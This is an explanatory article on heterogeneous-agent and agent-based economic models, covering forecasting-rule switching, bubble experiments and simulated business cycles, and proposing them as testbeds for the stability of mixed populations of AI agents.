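# Heterogeneous-agent economic models as tests of whether mixed populations of AI agents are stable

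## What is a heterogeneous-agent model, and how could it test AI agents?

A heterogeneous-agent model is an economic model whose households, firms or traders differ in ways that affect totals such as output, employment or prices, so a single average agent can't represent them. Economists use these models to study inequality, recessions, government policy and financial markets. They usually work by computer, because models with many different decision-makers can rarely be solved by hand. To test AI agents, a researcher can let trained software make some of the decisions in a simulated economy and observe whether the totals stay steady or start to swing.

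For decades macroeconomists mostly modelled the household sector as one person. This representative agent earns the nation's income, does its saving and consumes its output, and economists infer the economy's response to a tax or a productivity shock from that person's choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this was worse than a simplification. Economists want an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply meets demand in every market, to be unique and stable. Unless it is both, they can't say that an economy returns to it after a disturbance, or compare the equilibria before and after a tax change.

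A textbook individual's demand guarantees a single, stable equilibrium, but adding up many individuals' demands can lose both properties. In the 1970s Sonnenschein, Debreu and Mantel proved that the sum of individuals' excess demands (what people want to hold minus what they already own) is guaranteed to have only three properties: it varies continuously with prices, its value is zero at every set of prices, and it depends only on relative prices. These properties allow several equilibria, or unstable ones. An economist who replaces the crowd with one person therefore assumes stability and can't test whether the crowd would have had it. The replacement is valid only under severe conditions. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that it requires, among other things, utility that is linear in what people receive, so that the hundredth loaf adds as much utility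 as the first.

Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that even a population with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can generate any total demand that has the three properties, however badly behaved, so the trouble doesn't come only from large differences between people. Yet Hildenbrand and Grandmont, whose work Kirman also reviews, found cases in which spreading incomes or preferences more widely makes equilibrium unique and stable. In general, neither uniformity nor diversity determines whether a population is stable, and this applies to near-copies of one AI model as much as to people.

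Averages can also fail to predict what a population will do, because they leave out who is next to whom. *Aggregation in agent-based models of economies* (Page, 2012) describes five agents in a ring, each playing 0 or 1 and switching only when both neighbours play the opposite. If two agents play 1 and sit side by side, nobody ever switches. If an agent playing 0 sits between them, the number playing 1 falls to one at the next step and then to zero.

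### Agents, policies and expectations

With many agents, the modeller has to specify what each one sees and does. An agent is any decision-maker in the model, such as a bakery with a cash balance and a stock of bread. Its policy determines what it does given what it observes. For example, the bakery might cut its price by 5% if more bread than planned is left on the shelf. A learning rule determines how the agent changes its policy or its forecast after seeing results. The bakery might try an 8% cut if the 5% cut fails to clear the shelf three days in a row.

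Rational expectations is an assumption about forecasts: agents expect what the model itself implies. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, goes back to the example with which John Muth introduced the idea in 1961. Producers, say wheat farmers, decide this year how much to sell next year. Measure everything as a deviation from its long-run average, and let p be the price, pᵉ the price that the farmers expected when they planted, and u a supply shock such as the weather:

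demand = −βp

supply = γpᵉ + u

Setting the two equal gives

p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β

When farmers expect a high price, they plant more, and the price comes out low. With γ equal to β and ordinary weather, a forecast of 10 above average produces a price 10 below average. The rational forecast is the one that is right on average. If nobody can predict the weather, this forecast must satisfy pᵉ = −(γ/β)pᵉ, and the only solution is pᵉ = 0, the long-run average price. For larger models, Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, state the rational-expectations assumption in a more demanding form, that agents know all the relevant probabilities of their economy moving from one state to another.

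The fundamental price of an asset is the present value of its expected future payments. If a share pays 5 a year forever and investors require a 5% return, its fundamental price is 100. If it trades at 130 with the same expected payments, its buyers are counting on selling it to someone else for more.

### Two replacements for the representative agent

One family of models assumes equilibrium but lets households differ. In the textbook case, which Krusell and Smith published in 1998, all households start out alike, but luck in the labour market gives them different incomes and, over time, different wealth. A representative firm uses their labour and capital, and productivity shocks affect the whole economy. Every household maximises its lifetime utility, and wages and interest rates adjust so that markets clear. Households also have rational expectations, so to forecast interest rates, each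 one must forecast the distribution of wealth across the population. Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models add prices and wages that adjust slowly, a central bank, and a government that taxes and pays transfers.

Differences between households matter more for some questions than for others. Krusell and Smith found that mean wealth alone described the totals of their model economy well, a result they called approximate aggregation. *When Inequality Matters for Macro* offers a solution method that also works for economies where this result doesn't hold. The differences matter a great deal for fiscal stimulus. Moll (2026), in *New Frontiers in Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, cites work by Angeletos, Lian and Wolf in which a stimulus funded by government borrowing recovers 40 to 95% of its own cost, compared with none in a simpler model with only two types of household, savers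 and spenders.

These models are useful for tracing how an outside shock spreads through unequal households, but they don't explain crises well. Many of the usual solution methods either assume a single unexpected shock or approximate the economy's curved relationships with straight lines. Moll dismisses both approaches for questions such as financial crises, where the response is out of proportion to the shock. His 2026 lecture still lists no general, efficient method for solving the full problem, although it presents a promising candidate.

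The second family, agent-based models, does not assume equilibrium from the start. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer (2025) describe such a model as one that represents individuals' behaviour by computer to study what they produce together. The modeller writes a rule for each agent, runs all the rules step by step and adds up the results. Supply may come to match demand, but the modeller does not impose this. According to Moll, agent-based modellers typically drop rational expectations, optimisation and market clearing together, whereas he would drop only rational expectations about prices.

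Because nothing forces the totals to balance, booms and slumps can arise from the agents' interactions without an outside shock. Economists call these endogenous fluctuations. Axtell and Farmer, in *Corrigendum to Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, highlight the "Schumpeter Meeting Keynes" models, which generate growth, business cycles and crises in one framework. The weakness of agent-based models is that the modeller can choose among countless ways for agents to be less than fully rational, and a run under one set of choices shows little about any other. Axtell and Farmer compare each run to a sufficiency theorem: if agents start in states S and behave according to B, then after N interactions they end in states S′. A simulated crash therefore proves that the rules are sufficient to produce a crash, but it doesn't show whether a real crash happened that way or whether slightly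 different rules would have avoided it.

### The loop and the substitution

An agent-based model runs as a loop. At the start of each period, every agent observes part of the state of the economy, such as its own cash and stock, last period's price or what its neighbours did. Its policy turns this observation into an action, which might be an order, a wage offer or a new price. A rule that is part of the environment rather than any agent then combines the actions. In a market, this rule may be a formula that finds the price at which buy and sell orders balance. In a whole economy, it includes bookkeeping, so that whatever households spend becomes revenue for some firm. The result is a new state, which the agents observe in the next period.

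Small choices in the loop can change the result. Page cites work by Huberman and Glance in which patterns that appear when all agents move at the same time disappear when they move one at a time in random order.

A researcher can turn the loop into a testbed by keeping the environment fixed and changing the mix of agents in it. Muth's wheat market is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose γ/β is 1.2, weather has no effect, and the price starts 10 above average. If all farmers are naive and expect last year's price again, each year's deviation from the average is −1.2 times the last one. The deviations run 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 and grow without limit. If half the farmers instead always expect the long-run average, only the naive half reacts to last year's price, so the multiplier becomes −0.6. The deviations then run 10, −6, 3.6, −2.2 and fade away. With a naive share s, the multiplier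 is −1.2s, so the market settles whenever s is below five-sixths.

The naive farmers follow the same policy in both markets, but the market is stable when they are half the population and unstable when they are nine-tenths. Stability therefore depends on the population's composition (which kinds of agent, in what shares) and can't be judged from one kind of agent alone. Whether the steady farmers' forecast is rational also depends on the other farmers. Expecting the average is fully rational only if everybody does it; among naive farmers, a rational farmer would predict their overreaction and adjust planting in the opposite direction.

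If a trained AI agent replaces the farmer, its behavior can't be read from a single multiplier. Its policy is stored in a neural network's weights, or its decisions are a language model's replies to descriptions of the market, so the researcher has to run the loop to find out what happens. The procedure is otherwise the same. The researcher runs the original population, reruns it with a tenth and then half of the agents replaced by AI agents that face the same budgets, prices and shocks, and compares output, prices and business failures. Axtell and Farmer point out that the starting conditions and the seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random draws, typically determine a whole run, so the researcher repeats the comparison over many seeds before attributing a difference to the AI agents. Even then, if the original agents learn, some of the change will come from their adjustment to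 the AI agents.

Economists also use reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, just to solve equilibrium models. Moll reports solving a HANK economy this way in about four minutes. The learning there is the economist's method of calculation, and the households in the model don't learn, so the result is not evidence about how a population of learning agents would fare.

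### Four meanings of "stable"

Before comparing totals, a researcher has to decide what would count as trouble, and "stable" has at least four meanings in this work.

Stability can mean that the system converges to a rest point, or equilibrium. Page compares this to a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after any push. A system with several equilibria is like a marble in an egg carton, where a firm push moves it from one cup to another. Which equilibrium a population reaches can depend on how its members learn. Golman and Page constructed a game in which two learning rules, given the same starting point, almost never lead to the same equilibrium. Replacing agents with ones that learn differently can therefore change which equilibrium the population reaches, even when the possible equilibria stay the same.

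"Stable" can also mean low volatility, with only small movements around the average, even if they never stop. To a bank supervisor, it is more likely to mean no crashes and no bankruptcies. It can also mean that repeated runs end in the same place, which is different from each run converging. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and each time you draw a ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down in every run, but, as Page notes, it is equally likely to settle at any value.

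The invented series below show output over eight periods in five economies, each able to produce about 100. An economy converges if its last three values are equal. Volatility is low if the standard deviation is under 5. A crash is a fall of more than 20% in one period. Runs end alike if their final values are within 2 of each other.

| Economy | First run | Second run | Converges | Low volatility | No crash or bankruptcy | Runs end alike |
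|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | 100, 101, 100, 99, 100, 101, 100, 99 | same | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One boom | 100, 115, 130, 115, 100, 100, 100, 100 | same | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Turnover | 100 throughout; one firm in ten fails each period and a new one replaces it | same | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fork | 100, 102, 104, 105, 106, 106, 106, 106 | 100, 98, 96, 95, 94, 94, 94, 94 | yes | yes | yes | no |
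| Stagnation | 40 throughout | same | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Ripple, One boom, Turnover and Fork each fail just one of the four tests, and each fails a different one, so passing any three does not guarantee passing the fourth. These results depend partly on the cut-offs. If a crash is defined as a 10% fall, One boom fails two tests. Turnover's failure is the easiest to miss because its total stays constant. Page gives a purer example, in which six agents in a ring alternate between 0 and 1. Every agent switches at every step, but the number playing 1 is always three.

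Stagnation passes every test even though three-fifths of its capacity is idle. A population of very cautious AI agents, with firms that never hire and households that never spend, could pass too, so a test also has to report the level of output or employment. Page and Tassier found a similar problem when they simulated the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, in which people send messages that determine how much of a public good to supply and who pays for it. The mechanism has an efficient, stable equilibrium, but over a wide range of settings the agents moved away from it to the edge of the permitted messages and stayed there, at an inefficient outcome.

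## How can simple forecasting rules produce bubbles and crashes without outside shocks?

In Muth's wheat market, the share of naive farmers was fixed, and it determined whether the price settled. Real producers and traders drop forecasting rules that lose them money, so the mix of rules in a market depends on past prices and also affects later ones. *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) models this feedback for a financial asset. With only two forecasting rules and no news, the price in the model can climb for many periods and then collapse.

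### A market with two forecasting rules

Traders in the model divide their money between a safe asset, which turns 1 into R every period, and a stock that pays a dividend. They all know the average dividend, so they agree on the stock's fundamental price and disagree only about its future market price. A trader who expects the stock to earn more than the safe asset buys it. One who expects it to earn less sells it short, borrowing the stock and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Each period the price moves to the level at which purchases equal short sales.

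Let x be the gap between the market price and the fundamental price. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, shows that the market then reduces to one line:

R × (gap today) = average forecast of the gap tomorrow

Fundamentalists forecast a gap of zero and pay a cost C each period for the research behind that forecast. Trend followers pay nothing and forecast g times the last gap they saw. Traders have to forecast before today's price exists, so the last gap they saw is yesterday's. If trend followers make up a share n of all traders, then

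x(t) = (g/R) × n(t) × x(t−1)

The gap grows whenever n is above R/g. With R = 1.1 and g = 1.2, the values Hommes uses, R/g is 11/12, so trend followers need almost 92% of the market before they can push the price away from its fundamental value. If g is below R, even a market made up entirely of trend followers is stable.

The traders also choose between the rules. Each period they compare what the two rules earned in the period before, after costs, and the share of trend followers becomes

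n = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (profit of trend followers − profit of fundamentalists)))

Here β (unrelated to the β in Muth's demand curve) is the intensity of choice, which measures how strongly traders respond to a difference in profit between the rules. At β = 0, they ignore profits and split evenly. If trend following earns 1 more than the other rule, it attracts 73% of traders at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β goes to infinity, all traders choose whichever rule earned more.

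Now put the price at its fundamental value. Both rules forecast a gap of zero, nobody gains from trading, and the only difference between them is the research cost. The share of trend followers is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−βC)). A tiny gap hardly changes this, because trading profits depend on the gap multiplied by itself. The fundamental price loses its stability when

1/(1 + exp(−βC)) > R/g, which is the same as β > (1/C) × ln(R/(g − R))

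With C = 1, the threshold is ln 11, or about 2.40. *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance* (Hommes and Wagener, 2008) gives 2.37 for the same settings. At β = 2, trend followers make up 88% of the market and a small gap shrinks by about 4% a period. At β = 3, they make up 95% and the same gap grows by about 4% a period.

Just above the threshold, the price settles at a new level, above or below the fundamental price depending on where it started. According to Hommes and Wagener, these levels also become unstable from a β of about 3.33, and the price cycles around them. At still higher values the price becomes chaotic. Its path never repeats, and two markets that start almost identically soon follow very different paths. At β = 3.6, their simulated price shows temporary bubbles while trend followers dominate and sudden crashes when fundamentalists take over. Their simulations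 include some random noise. In one set it is about a millionth of a price unit, which is just enough to keep the price from staying forever at an unstable point and far too small to explain the size of the bubbles.

### Why the bubble bursts, and why quick switching starts it

The crash is easiest to follow in the extreme case where β is infinite. If everybody is a trend follower, the gap is multiplied by g/R each period, so it grows by 9.1%. It would have to grow by 10% for the stock to match the safe asset, so a fundamentalist could profit by selling the stock short. In units where a trader buys one share for each unit of extra return expected, that profit would be (R² − g) × x², which here is 0.01x², before paying for research. The trend followers, trading only with each other, break even.

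When the price is 5 above its fundamental value, a short seller makes 0.25, which doesn't cover the research cost of 1. The profit exceeds that cost only once the gap passes 10. A gap that starts at 1 passes 10 after 27 periods and reaches 11.4 in the next. By then fundamentalism has the better record, so everyone adopts it, and the price drops to its fundamental value in a single step. If g were above R² = 1.21, betting against the bubble would never pay, and Hommes and Wagener warn that prices may then grow without limit.

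After the crash, the price is back at its fundamental value, so both rules give the same forecast and the fundamentalists' research costs money without improving their returns. Traders who respond quickly to profit abandon the research, free-riding on the fundamentalists who keep the price in place, and the market becomes unstable when too many do this. When traders switch slowly, enough fundamentalists remain to keep it stable. This is why a higher β, which Hommes describes as a higher degree of rationality in choosing rules, makes the market less stable.

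Hommes finds the same mechanism in a market like Muth's, where farmers can buy a perfect forecast or use last year's price for free. With the earlier ratio of 1.2 between the supply and demand responses, the market becomes unstable when the naive share passes 11/12, compared with 5/6 when the other farmers expected the average price. Farmers with perfect foresight plant less when naive farmers plant too much, and more when they plant too little, so a smaller share of them is enough to keep the market stable.

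The instability can arise even when fundamentalists pay nothing for research. Hommes describes a version in which they face optimists, who always expect a price 0.2 above the fundamental price, and pessimists, who always expect one 0.2 below it. When β reaches about 37, the fundamental price becomes unstable and the price begins to cycle. In the limit of infinite β, the cycle repeats every four periods and the three rules earn the same on average. Adding trend following to the biased rules turns the cycles into chaos. Brock and Hommes, in *Rational Animal Spirits*, studied traders who judge rules by accumulated profits, and Hommes reports that longer memory leads to much the same sequence from a steady price to cycles and chaos.

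These results weaken Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that irrational speculators lose money to rational ones and so disappear. In Hommes and Wagener's four-rule market, a trader who always used the fundamentalist rule would have grown richer over time, while followers of the other rules would have become poorer. Traders still use the other rules because they choose based on last period's profit, and trend following does well during a bubble.

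An outsider might not notice that prices in such a market were wrong. Hommes and Wagener tried to forecast its returns by finding past stretches that resembled the present and averaging the returns that followed. This worked on the purely chaotic series, but the forecasts quickly got worse as they added noise. Economists often take unpredictable returns as a sign of an efficient market, but here returns were hard to predict even though the price was persistently wrong.

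### Six people in place of the rules

Do people forecast in this way? Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, tested this with markets of six people. Each participant played a pension fund's adviser and had one task, to forecast the price of a stock in each of 50 periods. A computer did the trading and set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

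The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, so the fundamental price is 3/0.05 = 60. According to *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which later reran the market with language models as the forecasters, the original participants knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated 60. They didn't know the pricing formula or what anyone else was forecasting. They earned up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy and nothing if they missed by 7 or more. The software rejected forecasts above 1,000, but participants learned of this limit only when they hit it.

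If all six participants forecast 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98. Each participant is off by less than 2 and earns over 90% of the maximum, even though the stock is worth only 60. If five of them keep forecasting 100, the sixth would have to forecast 97.7 to be exactly right. A participant who correctly worked out that the stock was worth 60, and forecast that, would earn nothing. Higher forecasts raise the price, which is a form of positive feedback, so a mistaken forecast can be nearly accurate when everyone shares it.

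The price ends up about 38 above its fundamental value, slightly less than the 40 people expected. This is because the Brock–Hommes equation divides the expected gap by R, which is 1.05 here. A bubble can therefore keep growing only if people expect a gap more than 5% larger than the last one they saw. If all six forecasters predict that the last price will repeat, the price drifts back to its fundamental value of 60. In the wheat market, the same rule made the price swing more and more widely.

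The participants did extrapolate, and bubbles formed in five of the six markets. By the measurements of Saxena and colleagues, the average peak across all six exceeded the fundamental price by about 12 times that price, which puts the peak near 790. The bubbles took almost 16 periods on average to reach their peak, and then about three to lose half of it. There was no news and the dividend never changed, so the swings came from the forecasters. Hommes and colleagues conclude that the bubbles are inconsistent with rational expectations and seem to come from trend chasing.

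The rate at which bubbles grow supports this. Rational expectations allow one kind of bubble, in which the gap grows at exactly the interest rate, because the expected gain then just compensates a holder for the low dividend. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes, 2012) studied the three markets with bubbles long enough to measure. Prices first grew at a roughly constant rate, and then the growth rate increased as the price rose. Participants became bolder over time, which the Brock–Hommes model doesn't capture because its trend followers multiply the gap by the same g however large it gets.

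The laboratory experiment gives weaker evidence about crashes than about rises. In the Brock–Hommes model, a bubble ends because betting against it becomes profitable, but the largest laboratory bubbles ended because forecasts hit the experimenters' ceiling of 1,000. The experiment does show how fast forecasts fall once the rise stops.

In a market of only six people, one odd forecast can also affect the price. Hüsler and colleagues found that one participant briefly interrupted a bubble, apparently by misplacing a decimal point. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2018), in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, therefore ran six markets of 92 to 104 people alongside 13 markets of six. Size made no clear difference, and both groups included calm markets and very large bubbles. Five of the 13 small markets were stable, a larger share than in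 the 2008 experiment, which may be due to a warning added to the design. Whenever the price rose above three times its fundamental value, each participant had a one-in-four chance of seeing the message "Experts say the stock market is overvalued." People who saw it raised their forecasts less than people who didn't, but in some markets the price still rose to the ceiling.

Changing the mix of traders had a stronger effect. Hommes and Wagener describe an earlier experiment in which fundamentalist robots traded alongside the six people. The robots always forecast 60, and their weight in the market grew as the price moved away from that value, up to a maximum of 26%. The price converged on 60 in some of these markets and kept oscillating around it in others, but long-lasting bubbles did not appear. Large, persistent swings were typical in the groups without robots. A minority of steady traders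 can thus prevent extrapolators from creating long-lasting bubbles, at least if the minority's weight grows as the price moves further from its fundamental value. The Brock–Hommes model does not guarantee this, because its traders abandon the fundamentalist rule whenever it stops being profitable.

### Feedback and the choice of rule

The sign of the feedback matters as much as the people. If the same market ran in reverse, high forecasts would lower the price, as they do in the wheat market. If all six people forecast 100, the price would be 40/1.05 below 60, or about 22, instead of 40/1.05 above it. Everyone would miss by 78 and know at once that something was wrong. Following the crowd would now cost them money, so they would soon stop.

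Experiments support this. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans cite work by Heemeijer and others which found that people reach the equilibrium much more easily under negative feedback than under positive feedback. The price tends to settle near its equilibrium after some early swings when feedback is negative, whereas under positive feedback people quickly agree with each other, but often on the wrong price. Negative feedback still doesn't guarantee that the price will reach equilibrium, as the example of the naive farmers showed.

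None of this explains why experiments with the same instructions and pay produce a calm market with one group and a bubble with another. In 2012, Anufriev and Hommes proposed the heuristic switching model as an answer. It assumes people have a few rules of thumb for forecasting prices. One is adaptive expectations, which moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest price. Others extend the recent trend, weakly or strongly. Another starts from an anchor and adds the last price change. In Hommes and Wagener's version, the anchor is halfway between 60 and the last price, so after prices of 66 and 70 the forecast is 65 + 4 = 69. If all six participants used this rule, the price would oscillate for the full 50 periods.

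People then move towards whichever rule would have forecast recent prices best. Under positive feedback this choice reinforces itself, so small chance differences in the first few prices can determine how the market develops. If those prices happen to rise, the strong trend rule forecasts them best and attracts more users, whose higher forecasts make the trend steeper. If they wobble around a level, the more cautious rules forecast better and gain users, and the market stays calm.

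The model fits the later experiment well. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans found that the anchoring rule dominated in the stable markets and the strong trend rule in those where bubbles formed. They could describe only about 29% of participants by one simple rule used throughout. Most people don't seem to have a fixed type, so counting trend followers before a market opens would be little help in predicting how many it will contain later.

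### When the rules themselves evolve

Brock and Hommes's traders choose from a fixed set of forecasting rules, whereas traders in the Santa Fe artificial stock market, which Arthur, Holland, LeBaron, Palmer and Tayler described in 1997, also develop new ones. Each simulated trader holds a collection of if–then forecasting rules. According to *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, these include simple fundamentalist rules, which compare the price with the stock's value, and chartist rules, which use patterns in past prices. Traders act on rules that have been accurate recently. Periodically, an algorithm modelled on natural selection replaces the worst rules with altered copies or combinations of better ones.

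When traders revise their rules slowly, the price converges to roughly what rational expectations would imply, but when they revise quickly, chartist rules take hold and the market goes through bubbles and crashes. A plausible reason is that traders who revise slowly judge a rule on a long record, in which passing trends cancel out, whereas under fast revision a rule that fits the current trend can spread while the trend lasts, and its users then prolong it. The revision rate governs how often traders create rules, while β governs how sharply they choose between existing ones, but raising either one leads to instability in its model.

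Turbulence in the Santa Fe market comes in bursts, as it does in real markets. Page attributes this to how adaptation spreads. In a calm market, few traders have a reason to change what they are doing. Once some do, the market changes for everyone else, and more traders have to adapt. Page also cites work by LeBaron in which crashes arise from a lack of heterogeneity. If most traders have come to rely on the same rule, they all want to sell at the same moment and few are left to buy.

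The mix of strategies can also shift without any trader switching strategy, because successful strategies accumulate money. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) treats trading strategies like species and the wealth invested in each one like the size of its population. Its simulated market contains value investors (called fundamentalists in this report), trend followers and noise traders, whose orders are largely random. A strategy's profits depend on how much money already follows it and its rivals. Profits and losses change these amounts, which in turn changes how the market behaves. Knowing how wealth is divided among the strategies helps to predict when prices will stray from fundamental value and when volatility will cluster.

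Testing a population of traders therefore requires knowing how much money each type of trader holds, as well as how many traders of each type there are. A market in which trend followers are a tenth of the traders but hold half the money may behave like one in which they are half the traders. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer call their model a toy, and few studies have applied the idea to real data, because researchers can rarely see what each trader holds. Regulators may be able to, since they have access to market participants' balance sheets.

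### Could these models produce anything?

A sceptic can object that a modeller who wants a crash need only keep trying rules until one produces it. Hommes and Wagener concede that the approach leaves "many degrees of freedom." They also list about a dozen quite different models that reproduce well-known features of financial data, such as clustered volatility and more extreme returns than a bell curve would predict. Since all these models match the same facts, we can't tell from the match which of them is right.

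Selection by profit partly answers this objection by narrowing the choice of rules, since people will abandon a rule that always loses. But some rules that lose in the long run still survive in these models. The experiments give a better answer. Participants followed trends without being told to, in a market where the researchers knew the fundamental price exactly and could rule out news as a cause. Their forecasts also show which rules people use, so modellers no longer have to invent them. People may still behave differently outside the laboratory, where they have more at stake and more information than a single price series.

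Economists can also estimate the models from market data. The Brock–Hommes model is small enough to be a standard test case for estimation methods. *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as by far the most popular model in that literature, and *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) also uses it.

Hommes and Wagener report that Boswijk and colleagues fitted a model in which investors switch between forecasting rules to yearly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2003. They found two clearly different groups of investors, with opposite expectations about the gap between the price-to-earnings ratio and its fundamental value. One group expects the gap to shrink to 80% of its size within a year. The other group, the trend followers, expects it to grow by almost 10%, faster than the 7.4% that would sustain a bubble. In the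 late 1990s, trend following outperformed for six years in a row, and most investors adopted it. When prices began to fall in 2000, they switched back, which hastened the fall. A statistical test rejects a simpler model without switching.

The least certain part of the estimate is the switching intensity, β, which comes out at 7.5 with a standard error of 4.9, so the data can't distinguish it from zero. Hommes and Wagener regard this as a common and fairly harmless problem in models of this type, since large changes in β barely alter the estimated shares. That is reasonable for describing past prices, but the uncertainty matters more for judging whether a market is close to becoming unstable, because in the Brock–Hommes model that depends on β.

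The estimated market also differs from the theoretical one in that its fundamentalists pay no research cost, so the two groups are equal in size when the gap is zero, whatever the switching intensity. Together they then expect next year's gap to be about 95% of the last one, and after discounting, a small gap shrinks by about 12% a year. By these estimates, the fundamental price is stable and a bubble needs an outside shock to start. This is consistent with Hommes and Wagener's account of the 1990s, in which good news about the internet started the rise and investors who switched to trend following made it much larger. The laboratory markets produced bubbles without any news, but the stock market evidence suggests that traders amplify outside shocks.

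## How do business cycles arise in simulated economies of rule-following firms and households?

Forecasts in an asset market move a price, but in a whole economy they also move jobs and incomes, because the wages one firm pays are what other firms' customers spend. In *Emergent Dynamics of a Macroeconomic Agent Based Model with Capital and Credit*, Assenza, Delli Gatti and Grazzini (2014) simulated an economy with 3,000 workers, 200 firms that make consumer goods, 50 firms that make machines for them, and one bank. No outside shock hits this economy as a whole, yet its output rises and falls and occasionally drops into a long slump.

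### One period, step by step

A worker earns a wage of 1 when employed and nothing otherwise. The worker's budget for each period is a weighted average of present and past income, plus 5% of savings. The latest income has a weight of only 4%, so when a worker loses a job, the income part of the budget shrinks by 4% a period, to about two-thirds of its earlier level after ten periods, and the worker spends from savings. The worker visits two random shops, buys from the cheaper one first, and tries the other if the first runs out. If both run out, the rest of the money stays in the bank. Each firm also has an owner, who lives on dividends and shops in the same way.

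After the shops close, a firm knows whether it has goods left over and whether its price was above or below the average. It then changes its price or its planned production, but never both:

| | Price below average | Price above average |
|---|---|---|
| **Sold out** | Raise the price | Raise production |
| **Goods left over** | Cut production | Cut the price |

Price changes are random, up to 10%. Each firm adjusts its production by 90% of the gap between what it made and what customers wanted. For example, if a bakery charged more than average and baked 100 loaves but could have sold 110, it plans to bake 109 in the next period. If it charged less than average and sold only 80 of the 100, it plans to bake 82 and throws the other 20 away, because consumer goods don't keep.

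Firms can shrink faster than they can grow. They can fire workers immediately and at no cost, but they may need machines to expand. Only a quarter of the consumer-goods firms can buy machines in any period, and a new machine comes into use one period after the firm orders it.

A firm without enough cash for wages and machines asks the bank for a loan. The bank uses its records of past bankruptcies to estimate how likely a firm with that much debt is to fail. It charges riskier firms more interest and limits each firm's debt so that the expected loss on any one borrower is at most 0.2% of the bank's equity (its own money). At the start of a run the bank has equity of 3,000, so the expected loss on each borrower can be up to 6. A firm with a 2% chance of failing can therefore owe up to 300 at an interest rate of under 3% a period, while one with a 10% chance can owe only 60 and pays over 10%.

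### From one bad forecast to a recession

Suppose a bakery overestimates demand. It has already paid wages for bread that it throws away, so it has to borrow to pay the next period's wages. The extra debt makes it look riskier, which raises its interest rate and lowers its credit limit. If its losses use up its equity, the bakery goes bankrupt. Its owner puts personal savings into a replacement firm and has less left to spend.

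The bank loses the loan, and this affects firms that made no mistake. Credit limits are proportional to the bank's equity, so if a run of failures reduces that equity from 3,000 to 2,700, a firm with a 10% chance of failing can owe at most 54 instead of 60. A firm already at its limit has to give up machines or workers. Fired workers gradually cut their spending, which leaves other bakeries with unsold bread, and some of these bakeries go bankrupt too.

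One failure probably does little harm when most firms have money to spare. A slump occurs only when many firms are in debt at once, and Assenza and colleagues describe how this happened in one run of their model. Around period 1,200, nearly everyone had a job and the consumer-goods firms were buying machines as fast as they could. The machine makers couldn't find enough workers to produce more, so many raised their prices, and money flowed to them from the consumer-goods firms. The consumer-goods firms borrowed to keep investing until their debts grew so large that the bank began to refuse them loans. They cut investment and then production, and because they account for most of the economy, total output fell too. The slump ended only when lower production had reduced their debts enough for the bank to lend again.

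Machine prices jumped a second time around period 1,700. Unlike the first jump, this one did not start a slump, because the consumer-goods firms had less debt and more cash by then.

To check this account, Assenza and colleagues removed parts of the model and ran each version 20 times. If machines are free, or if the bank treats every firm as safe and has unlimited equity, there are no crises and almost everyone has a job. Crises also disappear if firms ignore their sales and set prices and production at random around fixed values. Output then loses most of its momentum, with the correlation between one period's output and the next falling from 0.69 to 0.10. Both the crises and the ordinary cycles therefore depend on firms reacting to what other firms have done.

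### Small changes that tip the economy over

These results come from one set of parameter values. In *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013) took a simpler, related economy that has no machines and varied its parameters widely to see what kinds of behaviour it could produce.

The first parameter tested was the central bank's interest rate. Firms in the model borrow everything they need at rates below 5%, less at higher rates and nothing above 10%. The economy settles at low unemployment when the central bank's rate is below 2.1%, but above that, production collapses and almost nobody has a job. This tipping point is well below 5% partly because the lending bank adds a mark-up for indebted firms, so some of them pay 5% while the central bank's rate is still much lower.

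Expensive credit does so much damage because it slows hiring but not firing. A firm might be ten workers short in one period and ten over in the next. If it corrects half the gap each time, it hires five workers and then fires five. If it corrects 30% of a shortage but 50% of a surplus, it hires three and fires five. When every firm shrinks like this, total wages fall and demand falls with them, leaving firms with an even larger surplus of workers.

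Gualdi and colleagues then built a simplified model, Mark 0, to isolate this effect. It has nine parameters besides the number of firms, but only two determine what kind of economy it produces. One is the speed of hiring relative to firing. The other is the debt limit, which is how much a firm can owe, as a multiple of its wage bill, before it defaults.

| Hiring speed ÷ firing speed | Debt limit | Result |
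|---|---|---|
| Below a critical value (1 or less) | Any | Collapse, with almost nobody employed |
| Above it | Low | Lasting unemployment, as high as 50% near the critical value |
| Above it | Intermediate | Nearly full employment, interrupted by sudden waves of bankruptcy and unemployment |
| Above it | High | Full employment with small, regular fluctuations |

The boundaries can be very sharp. With no debt limit, unemployment jumps from zero to 100% at the critical hiring ratio. Gualdi and colleagues derive an approximate formula that puts this ratio at about 0.73 for one of the settings they simulated. In that setting, unemployment would be zero if firms hired at 75% of the speed at which they fire, and 100% if they hired at 70% of it.

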